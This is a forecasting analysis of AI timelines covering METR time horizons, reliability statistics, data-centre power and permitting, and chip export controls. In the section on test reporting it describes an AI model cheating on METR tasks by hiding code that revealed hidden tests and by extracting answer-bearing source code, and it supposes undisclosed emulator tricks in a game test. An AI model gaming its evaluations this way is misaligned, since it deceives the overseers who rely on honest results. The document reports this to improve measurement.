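Under some assumptions, repeated runs can show whether an agent's hazard, or rate of failure per minute, changes during a task. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a task of t minutes is as likely as succeeding once at a similar task of 2t minutes. The task length at which two runs have a 50% chance of both succeeding should therefore be half the ordinary horizon, the length at which a single run has a 50% chance. If it is less than half, the hazard falls on average during a task, and if it is more than half, the hazard rises.

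In METR's data, Zhao found no model for which the hazard clearly fell. For the strongest models, the two-run horizon was typically shorter than the single-run horizon by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4. A constant hazard would give a factor of 2, so this points to a rising hazard. Errors may compound within a task, or longer tasks may just be harder for AI than the human times suggest. The result isn't very solid. It disappears in the newer data when Zhao uses only tasks that people were timed completing, and the assumptions can't be verified from the data. Still, it removes the main argument that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

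The clearest pattern seems to be that an agent's successes cluster by task. If GPT-5 had the same 50% chance at every task near its horizon, it would succeed in both of two runs at a task 25% of the time. If it instead always solved a third of those tasks, never solved another third, and had even odds on the rest, it would succeed in both runs 42% of the time. An agent that has failed a task once is therefore less likely to succeed on a second attempt than its average success rate suggests.

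Nobody knows how long a task current agents can do with 99% reliability. For Opus 4.5 the constant-hazard model gives about 4 minutes, and extending METR's curve gives about 7 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### What a published test has to report

The treatment of cheating can change a result more than the model does. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR got three different horizons, depending on how it counted such runs:

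| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | – |

The lowest estimate is less than a day and a half of work and the highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR regards none of the estimates as robust. If a company published only the highest, its count of runs that ended with the right answer would be accurate, but its estimate would be useless for a forecast. Results from the Atari game could mislead in the same way. A model that can run code might read the character's position from the emulator's memory or reload a saved state before each hard jump, and if the report didn't mention this, the result would look like a pass.

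A claim about "50 steps" also needs a definition of a step, which could be a button press, a dictionary lookup or a command that runs a hundred lines of code. METR avoids this problem by measuring tasks by how long they take humans, but its results can't be converted into steps.

The number of runs matters because a short streak of successes is weak evidence of reliability. An agent with a true success rate of 74% will succeed in all ten runs of a ten-run test about once in 20 tests. Ruling out a rate below 90% by the same 1-in-20 standard takes 29 successes in a row.

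A report should also give both the share of tasks on which every attempt succeeded and the share on which at least one did. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt succeeds at least once in four attempts 94% of the time, but succeeds on all four only 6% of the time. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría, in which the task length at which all four runs succeed half the time was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon.

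One success at *Montezuma's Revenge* could be enough, since only the Turing criterion contains the word "reliably". But a developer who publishes the best of ten 100-hour runs has used 1,000 hours of play, and a strict panel could count that against the system, so the developer should report the total.

Human help is easy to overlook when it comes between runs. If an engineer sees the model die in one room and adds a hint about that room to the prompt, the next run includes a human correction, even if nobody touches the controls.

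Cost shows whether anyone else could repeat the result, and whether the agent simply had more resources than the people it beat. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an attempt to take cost into account. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run on speeding up the training of a small language model. Human volunteers had done this at a cost equivalent to about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The largest budget at which a model was still as cost-effective as people ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise.

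### Do agents already manage 50 steps?

In 2025, models reliably completed long chains of simple steps with definite answers. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words' values a model could look up in a dictionary and add together in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. If errors are independent, these results also give the chance of completing 50 steps.

| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied chance of completing 50 steps |
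|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 97.5% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 97.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 91.1% |

Reasoning made most of the difference. Large models that had to answer at once couldn't manage more than six steps.

In *Pokémon Blue* and ARC-AGI-3, models got through long series of moves that depended on each other, which is better evidence than adding numbers in one reply. Many of METR's longer tasks also require an agent to debug a program repeatedly, with each fix revealing the next problem. Adding numbers in one reply is not quite an agent chain, because the model takes no actions and changes nothing in its surroundings. The steps also don't really depend on each other, since the model could add the numbers in any order.

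None of this shows 90% reliability over 50 varied steps in an unfamiliar setting. Opus 4.5, one of the best models of late 2025, had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which suggests that reliability was still poor then, although it has presumably improved a lot since. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, closing a gap as wide as the one between Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons takes about a year.

Sinha and colleagues published their results in September 2025, so the entry in the key-factors list was already partly out of date when it appeared on the October 2025 copy of the question page. Another announcement that an agent has completed 50 or 500 steps should change a forecast very little, unless the steps involve reading a moving screen or the success rate is far above 90%.

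### How much the date should move

More reliable chains of actions would barely help with the SAT and Winograd tests, because a mistake on one question doesn't affect the next. They could matter more in a long conversation, since a program can't take back a message that reveals it is a machine. If each reply had a 1% chance of doing so, the program would get through 50 replies undetected only 60.5% of the time. But in Jones and Bergen's experiments, LLaMa did as well in 15-minute conversations as in five-minute ones, which doesn't suggest that errors compound. The software can also have the model reread each draft before sending it.

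The Atari game depends much more on long chains of actions, but a player can die hundreds of times and still pass, because the 100-hour limit includes failed attempts. As a rough illustration, suppose a tour of all 24 rooms takes half an hour and includes 200 risky moves, any of which ends the tour if it fails. The player then has time for 200 tours.

| Success per risky move | Chance that one tour succeeds | Chance that at least one of 200 succeeds |
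|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.004% | 0.7% |
| 97% | 0.2% | 36% |
| 98% | 1.8% | 97% |
| 99% | 13% | almost 100% |

An agent that fails 98 tours in 100, which is very poor by the usual standard, would almost certainly pass. The real requirement is probably even lower, because failed tours end early, the game gives the player spare lives, and a lenient panel might let the agent spread its visits over several games. But a pass goes from very unlikely to nearly certain as the success rate per move rises from 95% to 98%, so a modest improvement in the models could take them from failing to passing within one or two releases.

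The table assumes that failures are random. If they bunch together in the game as they do in METR's tasks, an agent might reliably make most jumps but always miss a particular one. Two hundred attempts would then be no better than one, and greater reliability on the other jumps wouldn't help. The agent would need to see more precisely, or to learn from its deaths and change its timing.

A forecaster might put 50% on current models already being accurate enough, 30% on their being slightly too inaccurate, and 20% on there being a jump they always miss. Faster progress on reliability would help mainly in the second case. If it brought a pass forward by six months there, the average date would be 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 months earlier, which is a sensible size for the whole adjustment.

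The AI Futures Project's forecasts partly depend on METR's time horizons. Anyone who has already chosen an earlier date because of those forecasts should adjust less for the time horizons, to avoid counting the same progress twice.

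## Chips, electricity and building permits

Building a large data centre and training a model in it takes about three years at the usual pace, and longer if the site must wait for a grid connection. A shortage of chips or electricity that begins now can therefore do little to delay a system that would appear in 2027, the crowd's median forecast. A shortage matters more for later dates. If the growth of computing power slowed sharply in 2028, a system that would otherwise have appeared in late 2029 could come 8 to 17 months later.

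### How fast computing power is growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. Training compute is the number of calculations a company uses to train a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calculates that if the trend continued until 2030, companies could train models with roughly 3,000 times as much compute as at the start of 2026.

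Most of the growth in training compute comes from spending more money. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. Together, these imply that compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured rate.

By Epoch AI's count, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. The largest buyers' spending plans imply a similar rate. Tom's Hardware reported after the first-quarter results that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025. With 49% more performance per dollar, that would buy about 2.6 times as much computing power as in 2025, if the share of spending going to chips stayed the same.

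Leading AI companies' compute can grow faster than the world's total only if their share of it rises. If a company had 10% of the world's AI compute, and its compute grew fivefold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, its share would be 20% after one year, 40% after two and 80% after three. In *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to keep growing faster than the total in 2026, but to depend more directly on total production within a few years.

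Total production is unlikely to speed up enough to close the gap. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If chips keep improving at the current rate, spending would have to grow about 3.4-fold a year for total compute to grow fivefold a year. Spending would then reach $11 trillion after two years, more than a third of the annual output of the United States.

Training runs also can't get longer indefinitely. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown by about 1.4 times a year, and argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a company that started later could use better chips and methods and finish with a better model. On current trends, frontier training runs will reach nine months around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If training time stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute growth would fall from 5 to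 about 3.6 times a year.

### From a spending decision to a trained model

A company that wants more compute has to order chips, find a site, get permits, arrange electricity, build and equip the data center, and then train a model. Many of these stages overlap, so the total time is less than the sum of their durations. The figures for grid connections and transformers come from Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center*, and the range of construction times comes from GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

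| Stage | Typical duration |
|---|---|
| Grid connection for a large site | 4 years or more (12–18 months in 2022) |
| Delivery of a large power transformer | 2–4 years |
| Construction, from clearing the land to 1 gigawatt | about 2.1 years, with a range from just over 1 year to about 3.6 |
| Fitting out, from finished roof to first operation (part of construction) | about 5 months |
| Training a frontier model | up to about 9 months |

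One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Suppose a company decides in December 2026 to build a gigawatt site, breaks ground at once and has its own source of power. At the typical pace, the site reaches full power in January 2029 and the first long training run ends that October. If the company finishes construction in 12 months, the run ends in September 2028. If it must wait four years for grid power, the run ends in September 2031. Companies can start training when only part of a site is running, so the first useful model may come sooner.

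In 2026, the grid connection was the slowest stage for any site that needed one. For sites with their own power, the slowest stage was construction or the delivery of electrical equipment.

Epoch AI dates these stages from satellite images, permits and company statements. It counts construction from the first visible land clearing, which leaves out the months or years a developer spends finding land and negotiating for power. Epoch AI assumes fitting out takes five months, and extends this if the images show no cooling or power equipment by then. The sample includes only projects that got far enough to track, so it is weak evidence about those that never started.

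Those failures are common. SynMax, a company that sells construction-tracking data, counted nearly 600 projects once announced for 2026, totaling more than 30 gigawatts. It now expects around 200 to open, totaling 10 gigawatts. Sites for the leading AI companies probably do better because they have more money behind them, but they are delayed too. In May, Quartz (2026) reported that Epoch AI expected five gigawatt-scale sites to come online during the year, with a 12-month target for Colossus 2 in Memphis. In November, Epoch AI still described the largest sites as approaching a gigawatt, so some of the five are probably late.

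### Chips and memory

Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked in layers next to the processor so that it can supply data fast enough. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. SK Hynix and Micron said in late 2025 that customers had already bought their HBM output for 2026. New memory factories take years to build, so supply can't rise quickly, and extra processors are useless without the memory.

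Memory makers can switch existing production lines from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), although HBM takes about three times as much silicon for the same capacity. A shortage hurts phone and laptop makers first, because AI companies can usually outbid them. But AI companies still pay more for each chip, so they can buy fewer with a fixed budget.

The supply of AI chips has kept growing despite the shortage. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. The newer chips were also more powerful, so the total computing power shipped doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2, has the equivalent of 1.5 million. One supplier's quarter could be unusual, so the 2.5-fold annual growth for the whole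 industry is a better guide. Supply also depends on factories in Taiwan, and export rules affect who can buy the chips.

### Electricity and the grid

The United States currently generates enough electricity for AI. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, and that 30 gigawatts is about 5% of the country's average generation. Delivering a gigawatt to one place is harder, because the local lines and substations may not be able to carry it, and the grid operator has to study how a new connection would affect other grid users before approving it.

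Power plants have to wait for connections as well. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted more than 2,060 gigawatts of generation and storage seeking a grid connection at the end of 2025, according to Electrical Contractor. That is over twice the country's installed capacity. Many of these projects will never be built, but grid operators still have to study them.

#### Federal rules

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and the power plants and lines that serve them. Most sites are on private land and mainly need state and local permits, so the order probably helps less than it sounds. The federal government has more influence over the grid through the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states.

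In June 2026 FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for very large customers or propose better ones. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that the orders fell short of what the Trump administration had wanted. The operators replied in November. The law firm Holland & Knight's summary, *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), finds similar tools in the proposals but no common national approach. Several operators would let a data centre connect sooner if it agreed to use less power when the grid was short, and most want large customers to pay for upgrades in advance.

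PJM, which runs the grid from Chicago to the mid-Atlantic coast, is the most important case. In 2025 it forecast that peak demand would grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, 30 of them from data centres. It expects a shortfall from 2027. PJM had proposed that in an emergency it would cut off large new customers first, unless they brought matching new generation. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, reports that FERC, the federal energy regulator, rejected most of the proposal in October because it intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory. The decision removed a threat to data centres but did not fix the shortfall. State officials now have to decide who loses power first, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*.

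PJM's newer proposal would study data centres and power plants together in a 12-month process, which PJM says should be twice as fast as the present one. But The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* reports that PJM expects to accept the first applications in late November 2027. The first studies would finish around the end of 2028, and any new lines would come after that. The plan also includes temporary connections for customers that can cut their use within five minutes of an order. PJM would suspend a customer for 120 days for failing once to do so and end the service after a second failure. These connections could suit training runs, which can save their progress and resume later, better than chatbot services with customers waiting.

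### The Texas pause

Texas shows how quickly politics can change a construction schedule. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking to join the state's main grid, and told regulators to stop approving connections until the audit was finished. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that large customers were asking for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, and that about 90% of the requests came from data centres.

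ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, postponed Batch Zero, its first group study of large customers. Cobler (2026), in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*, reports that an audit covered 250 to 300 projects from that group and that ERCOT expected it to take "several months". ERCOT had already planned most of the checks but moved them earlier.

The order may not have applied in the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's grid, or to sites that ran entirely on their own power, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Abbott narrowed these gaps on 21 September by also telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres. That agency handles air-pollution permits, which a site with gas generators would normally need. In October, campaigners found that some construction permits were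 still being approved.

Abbott lost his re-election bid to Gina Hinojosa on 3 November. Ten days later his office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, and by 16 November the agency was issuing permits again. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* mentions a permit for a $24 billion data centre that SpaceX plans at Starbase.

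National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no sign by 28 November that Texas had ended its pause on grid connections, so news reports that the pause had been lifted were only partly right. ERCOT's reports were due on 10 December, and the state's utility commission planned to discuss them on 17 December, four and a half months after the pause began. Fox 7 Austin reports that Hinojosa takes office in January and has promised an immediate moratorium until legislators pass stricter laws, so the wait could easily grow.

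ERCOT's sorting suggests that much of the queue was speculative. In September it provisionally put 204 projects totalling 66 gigawatts in its top tier and 158 projects totalling 128 gigawatts in a second. It excluded 373 projects totalling 302 gigawatts. Even the top tier is more than twice what all American AI data centres are likely to need by late 2027, so a forecaster shouldn't count 474 gigawatts as lost computing power. The projects that matter to the forecast are the few that already had buildings and chips and were waiting for ERCOT to switch them on.

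Data centres also face opposition outside Texas. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, a review of the sites that OpenAI and its partners are building, mentions a ban on future data centres in Lordstown, Ohio, and local resistance to a site in Michigan.

### Ways round the grid

Developers usually avoid the queue by generating electricity on site, mostly from gas. Mondaq's *“Large Loads”—Meaning Data Centers—Won’t Wait*, which summarises an article by two energy economists, calls electricity the main constraint on data centres and describes developers using off-grid power to avoid it. Gas suits them because the United States has a large and competitive pipeline network. After Abbott's order, Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) advised developers in a hurry to consider starting without ERCOT.

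Private power usually costs more, but AI companies can afford it. A data centre drawing one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. Paying an extra 5 cents for each would cost about $440 million a year, under 2% of the planned cost of SpaceX's Starbase data centre. A company should accept that if the alternative is leaving billions of dollars of chips idle.

On-site power is also subject to delays, because generators take a long time to arrive and the site still needs transformers and an air permit. PJM has also proposed letting a customer set no more than 50 megawatts of on-site generation against its grid use, with some exemptions. A site with no grid connection would avoid that limit but would need spare generators for breakdowns.

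Reviving an old power plant is another way to get more electricity. Constellation Energy is restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, now called the Crane Clean Energy Center, but the United States has few such plants left to restart. Companies can also spread a training run over several sites, each with a smaller grid connection, or build where the local grid has spare capacity.

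These options make it unlikely that the four-year grid queue will delay every company by four years. They also make it more likely that the largest and richest companies will keep growing while smaller ones wait, and one of the largest will probably have the first system that passes.

### Working out a delay

A model's performance depends on how much compute its developer uses to train it and how efficiently. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying training compute by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, it triples effective compute for the same amount of training compute.

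Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If growth in training compute slows to 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which the world's total supply of compute grows, effective compute grows 7.5-fold. Because growth compounds, the pace of progress depends on the logarithms of these factors, and ln 7.5 / ln 15 = 0.74. Progress therefore runs at 74% of its former pace, and 24 months of progress takes about 32 months.

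The threefold figure is close to an estimate cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The estimate comes from a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the compute needed to reach a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency each year, with a 95% interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

More recent estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a rate of about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives its author's best guess as tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. These figures include gains from better training data and the later stages of training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a still higher estimate,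 but it measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. A developer that is catching up can learn from the leader's outputs, so that rate overstates how fast the leader advances.

After the slowdown, 24 months of progress would take 29 months if algorithms improve tenfold and 27 months if they improve fiftyfold. A chip shortage matters less when algorithms improve faster, provided that they keep improving at the same rate when compute is scarce.

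### Whether better algorithms need more compute

That condition may be false, because researchers test new ideas by training models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) works out what follows if experiments limit progress. It models METR's time horizon as a function of A × C, where C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. A improves at a rate proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is the compute used for experiments. More experiments bring faster progress if λ is positive, and ideas get harder to find if β is positive.

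When E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. Whitfill and colleagues then assume that companies split their compute between experiments and training in fixed proportions. Since both the time horizon and compute grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that the two rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the time horizon.

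In the worked example, the growth rate of compute falls to ln 2.5 / ln 5, or 57%, of its old value. Under this model, the rate of all AI progress also falls to 57% of its old value, so progress that would have taken 24 months takes 42, however fast algorithms were improving before.

Whitfill and colleagues also consider a version in which researchers' labour matters as well as experiments. The middle column below uses that idea, assuming that half of algorithmic growth comes from growth in experimental compute, which slows along with training compute, and half from growth in labour, which doesn't slow.

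| Algorithmic gain per year before the slowdown | Algorithms unaffected | Half dependent on compute | Fully dependent on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 34 months | 38 months | 42 months |
| 3-fold | 32 months | 37 months | 42 months |
| 10-fold | 29 months | 34 months | 42 months |
| 50-fold | 27 months | 33 months | 42 months |

The answer depends more on whether improving algorithms requires compute than on how fast they were improving. The slowdown would take some months to fully affect algorithmic progress, so the times in the last two columns are slightly too long.

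#### Evidence that they do

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the claim that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most improvements gave less than a twofold gain. All of them together, including the switch to the transformer, the modern network design, gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate results.

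They found the missing gains by comparing transformers with the older LSTM design at different sizes. The transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher level that took more compute to reach. By their extrapolation, the switch from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Much of the progress that seemed to come from new ideas may have come from a few old ones that yielded larger gains as companies used more compute. If so, slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress.

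However, the conclusions extrapolate about five orders of magnitude beyond the compute used in the experiments, where the largest model had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a modern one. The experiments also leave out improvements in data, which Epoch AI's author thinks account for much of recent progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that a direct test would compare gains at very different compute budgets, and leaves it for future work.

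In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team draws a similar conclusion from past research. The team reports that developers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest advances, and could not simply scale them up from small versions.

#### Evidence that they can manage without

Whitfill and colleagues checked their model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms stay the same and only compute varies. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line, as their model requires, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest language models. This supports the link between compute and performance but doesn't test whether algorithmic progress would stall without more experiments.

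Later developments count against the strict version. The doubling time of METR's time horizon fell from seven months to about 3.6, so the horizon's growth rate roughly doubled. If that rate were proportional to the growth rate of compute, compute growth would have had to rise from fivefold to about 25-fold a year. Epoch AI's trend for training compute is still fivefold a year, and METR was confident that faster compute growth did not cause the speed-up at Anthropic. Experimental compute might have grown faster than training compute, but hardly by that much.

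AI assistance with research is plausibly part of the explanation, because it adds labour, which the strict version of the model leaves out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experimental compute as one of several possible bottlenecks, along with human labour, compute for running AI researchers, and compute for training. Researchers short of chips would presumably also choose their experiments more carefully. The middle column of the table, 33 to 38 months, seems the most reasonable guess.

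### Compute contracts in company filings

One of Metaculus's key factors is the number of multi-year contracts for computing and data-centre space. Publicly traded companies report such contracts in their filings, often as "remaining performance obligations", meaning contracted revenue they have not yet earned. In September 2025 the cloud company Oracle reported $455 billion in these obligations, up from $138 billion three months earlier. The Wall Street Journal reported that most of the increase came from one contract with OpenAI, worth $300 billion over about five years from 2027.

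Such a contract is better evidence than a press release because lawyers and auditors have looked at it and the buyer usually pays a penalty for backing out. It shows roughly how much compute an AI company expects to want and when. It can also help a builder borrow money for construction, so more contracts should make later capacity available sooner.

The totals are easy to misread. The contract with OpenAI averages $60 billion a year, several times what the company earned in 2025, so it depends on OpenAI's future growth and fundraising. The same gigawatt can appear in an AI company's announcement, a cloud provider's filing and a landlord's lease, and adding them up would count it three times. Much of the capacity will serve users instead of training new models. Higher memory prices can raise the value of a contract without adding any chips.

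A signed contract doesn't guarantee that a site will get electricity. OpenAI pulled out of a planned expansion of its data centre in Abilene, Texas, after construction there had begun. Deposits for a grid connection are even weaker evidence that a site will be powered. Most large customers had to deposit $50,000 per megawatt to join ERCOT's first study, or $50 million for a gigawatt site that would cost tens of billions to build. A developer might pay that just to keep a place in the queue.

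For a forecast, the best figures in a filing are those closest to delivery, such as the revenue a company expects to earn within 12 months. Satellite images of finished cooling equipment are better still. A forecaster can learn almost nothing about 2027 from a five-year contract signed in December 2026.

### Which dates a delay can move

A newly trained model released in September 2027 will probably have used computers that were running by early 2027. Those chips and buildings already exist or are nearly finished. Delaying a new data centre from early to late 2028 would make no difference to such a model. The Texas pause could matter slightly more if it kept finished buildings switched off during the winter, but the leading companies have sites in several states and could use one outside Texas.

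A pass may not require a new model. If a current model can already get through *Montezuma's Revenge*, no plausible chip shortage would stop someone from paying for the run.

The crowd's upper quartile, 1 November 2029, is more sensitive to a slowdown in compute growth. Suppose that growth falls from 5 to 2.5 times a year at the start of 2028. A pass expected on 1 November 2029 would then be expected in June 2030 if algorithms improve threefold a year regardless of compute, or in March 2031 if their improvement depends entirely on compute. Whitfill and colleagues found much longer delays for more distant milestones. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, they estimated that AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029.

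A slowdown would add those 8 to 17 months if a pass depended on training a better model. A forecaster might give such a slowdown a 50% chance and think that half of the late scenarios depend on better models and the other half on someone making an attempt. That forecaster should then move the upper quartile later by about a quarter of the full delay, or two to four months, and the median by a few days at most.

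## Export controls on chips and memory

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the AI chips, memory and chipmaking tools that Chinese companies can buy. These controls can delay by months the first Chinese system that passes the four tests. But the Metaculus question is about when the first such system appears anywhere. The developers with the best models are American, and export rules don't stop them from buying chips at home, so the controls should move that date by days or weeks at most.

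### What needs a licence

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of goods that companies can't export to certain countries without a licence. For most advanced chips bound for China, it applies a "presumption of denial", which means it refuses a licence unless the exporter has a very good reason. Under "case-by-case review", it considers each application without that presumption.

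BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It does twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Since late 2023, data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more have needed a licence, as have some weaker ones with high performance for their area.

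The United States added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to its export controls in December 2024. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the rules as aimed at delaying China's development of advanced AI and of its own chip industry. They cover memory with more than 2 gigabytes a second of bandwidth per square millimetre, which included all HBM in production at the time. Two of the three main manufacturers are South Korean, but they also need a US licence to sell HBM to China because the United States claims control over foreign goods made with American technology.

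Controls on chipmaking tools depend on allies. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Since 2023, the Netherlands has also required licences for some of ASML's older machines, and Japan has required them for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. Tool controls act slowly because they limit how many chips a Chinese factory can make years later.

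### Changes since 2022

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for powerful AI chips with fast connections, and for tools to make advanced chips |
| October 2023 | Connection speed no longer matters; more countries need licences, as do Chinese companies' operations abroad |
| December 2024 | Licences for HBM and more chipmaking tools |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing plan (the AI Diffusion Rule); stricter checks on who orders chips from factories |
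| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips |
| November 2026 | Licences for renting many chips to Chinese companies; repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule |

Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit just inside the limits. The 2022 rules covered only chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower connections. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap in November 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,400. The Trump administration blocked H20 sales to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision that summer.

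### The terms for H200 sales

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. A chip can get case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with about 20,900 and 6,000. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are too powerful, and The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the H200 is two generations behind the company's leading chips. The exporter must also show that:

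- the sale won't delay any American order or take factory capacity away from American customers;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau won't exceed half of the number shipped to customers in the United States;
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment;
- the buyer will screen its own customers and block unauthorised remote use.

Very few chips seem to have reached mainland China under these terms. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 H200s each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). That is under 1% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest known data centre.

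Their American licences allowed far more, up to 100,000 chips per company, though most of these had to stay outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The Standard's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* reports that Washington had approved ten buyers and that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. In November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping them and had no plans to resume.

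Beijing was the main obstacle. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites two unnamed people who said about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. This number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000, each would have cost $4,000. At an assumed price of $30,000, it would have paid for 80,000, which fits better with several companies receiving 10,000 each. The larger figure may include chips Nvidia hadn't yet sold or chips that came through other channels, or it may be wrong.

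### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that couldn't buy restricted chips could often rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the October 2023 rule banned exports to other countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but didn't specify whether renting counted. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly because data centres there served Chinese customers.

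A new rule closed most of this gap on 19 November 2026. A supplier anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Linked data centres count as one. The limit equals about 750 H100s or H200s, and commercial recommendation systems are exempt, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

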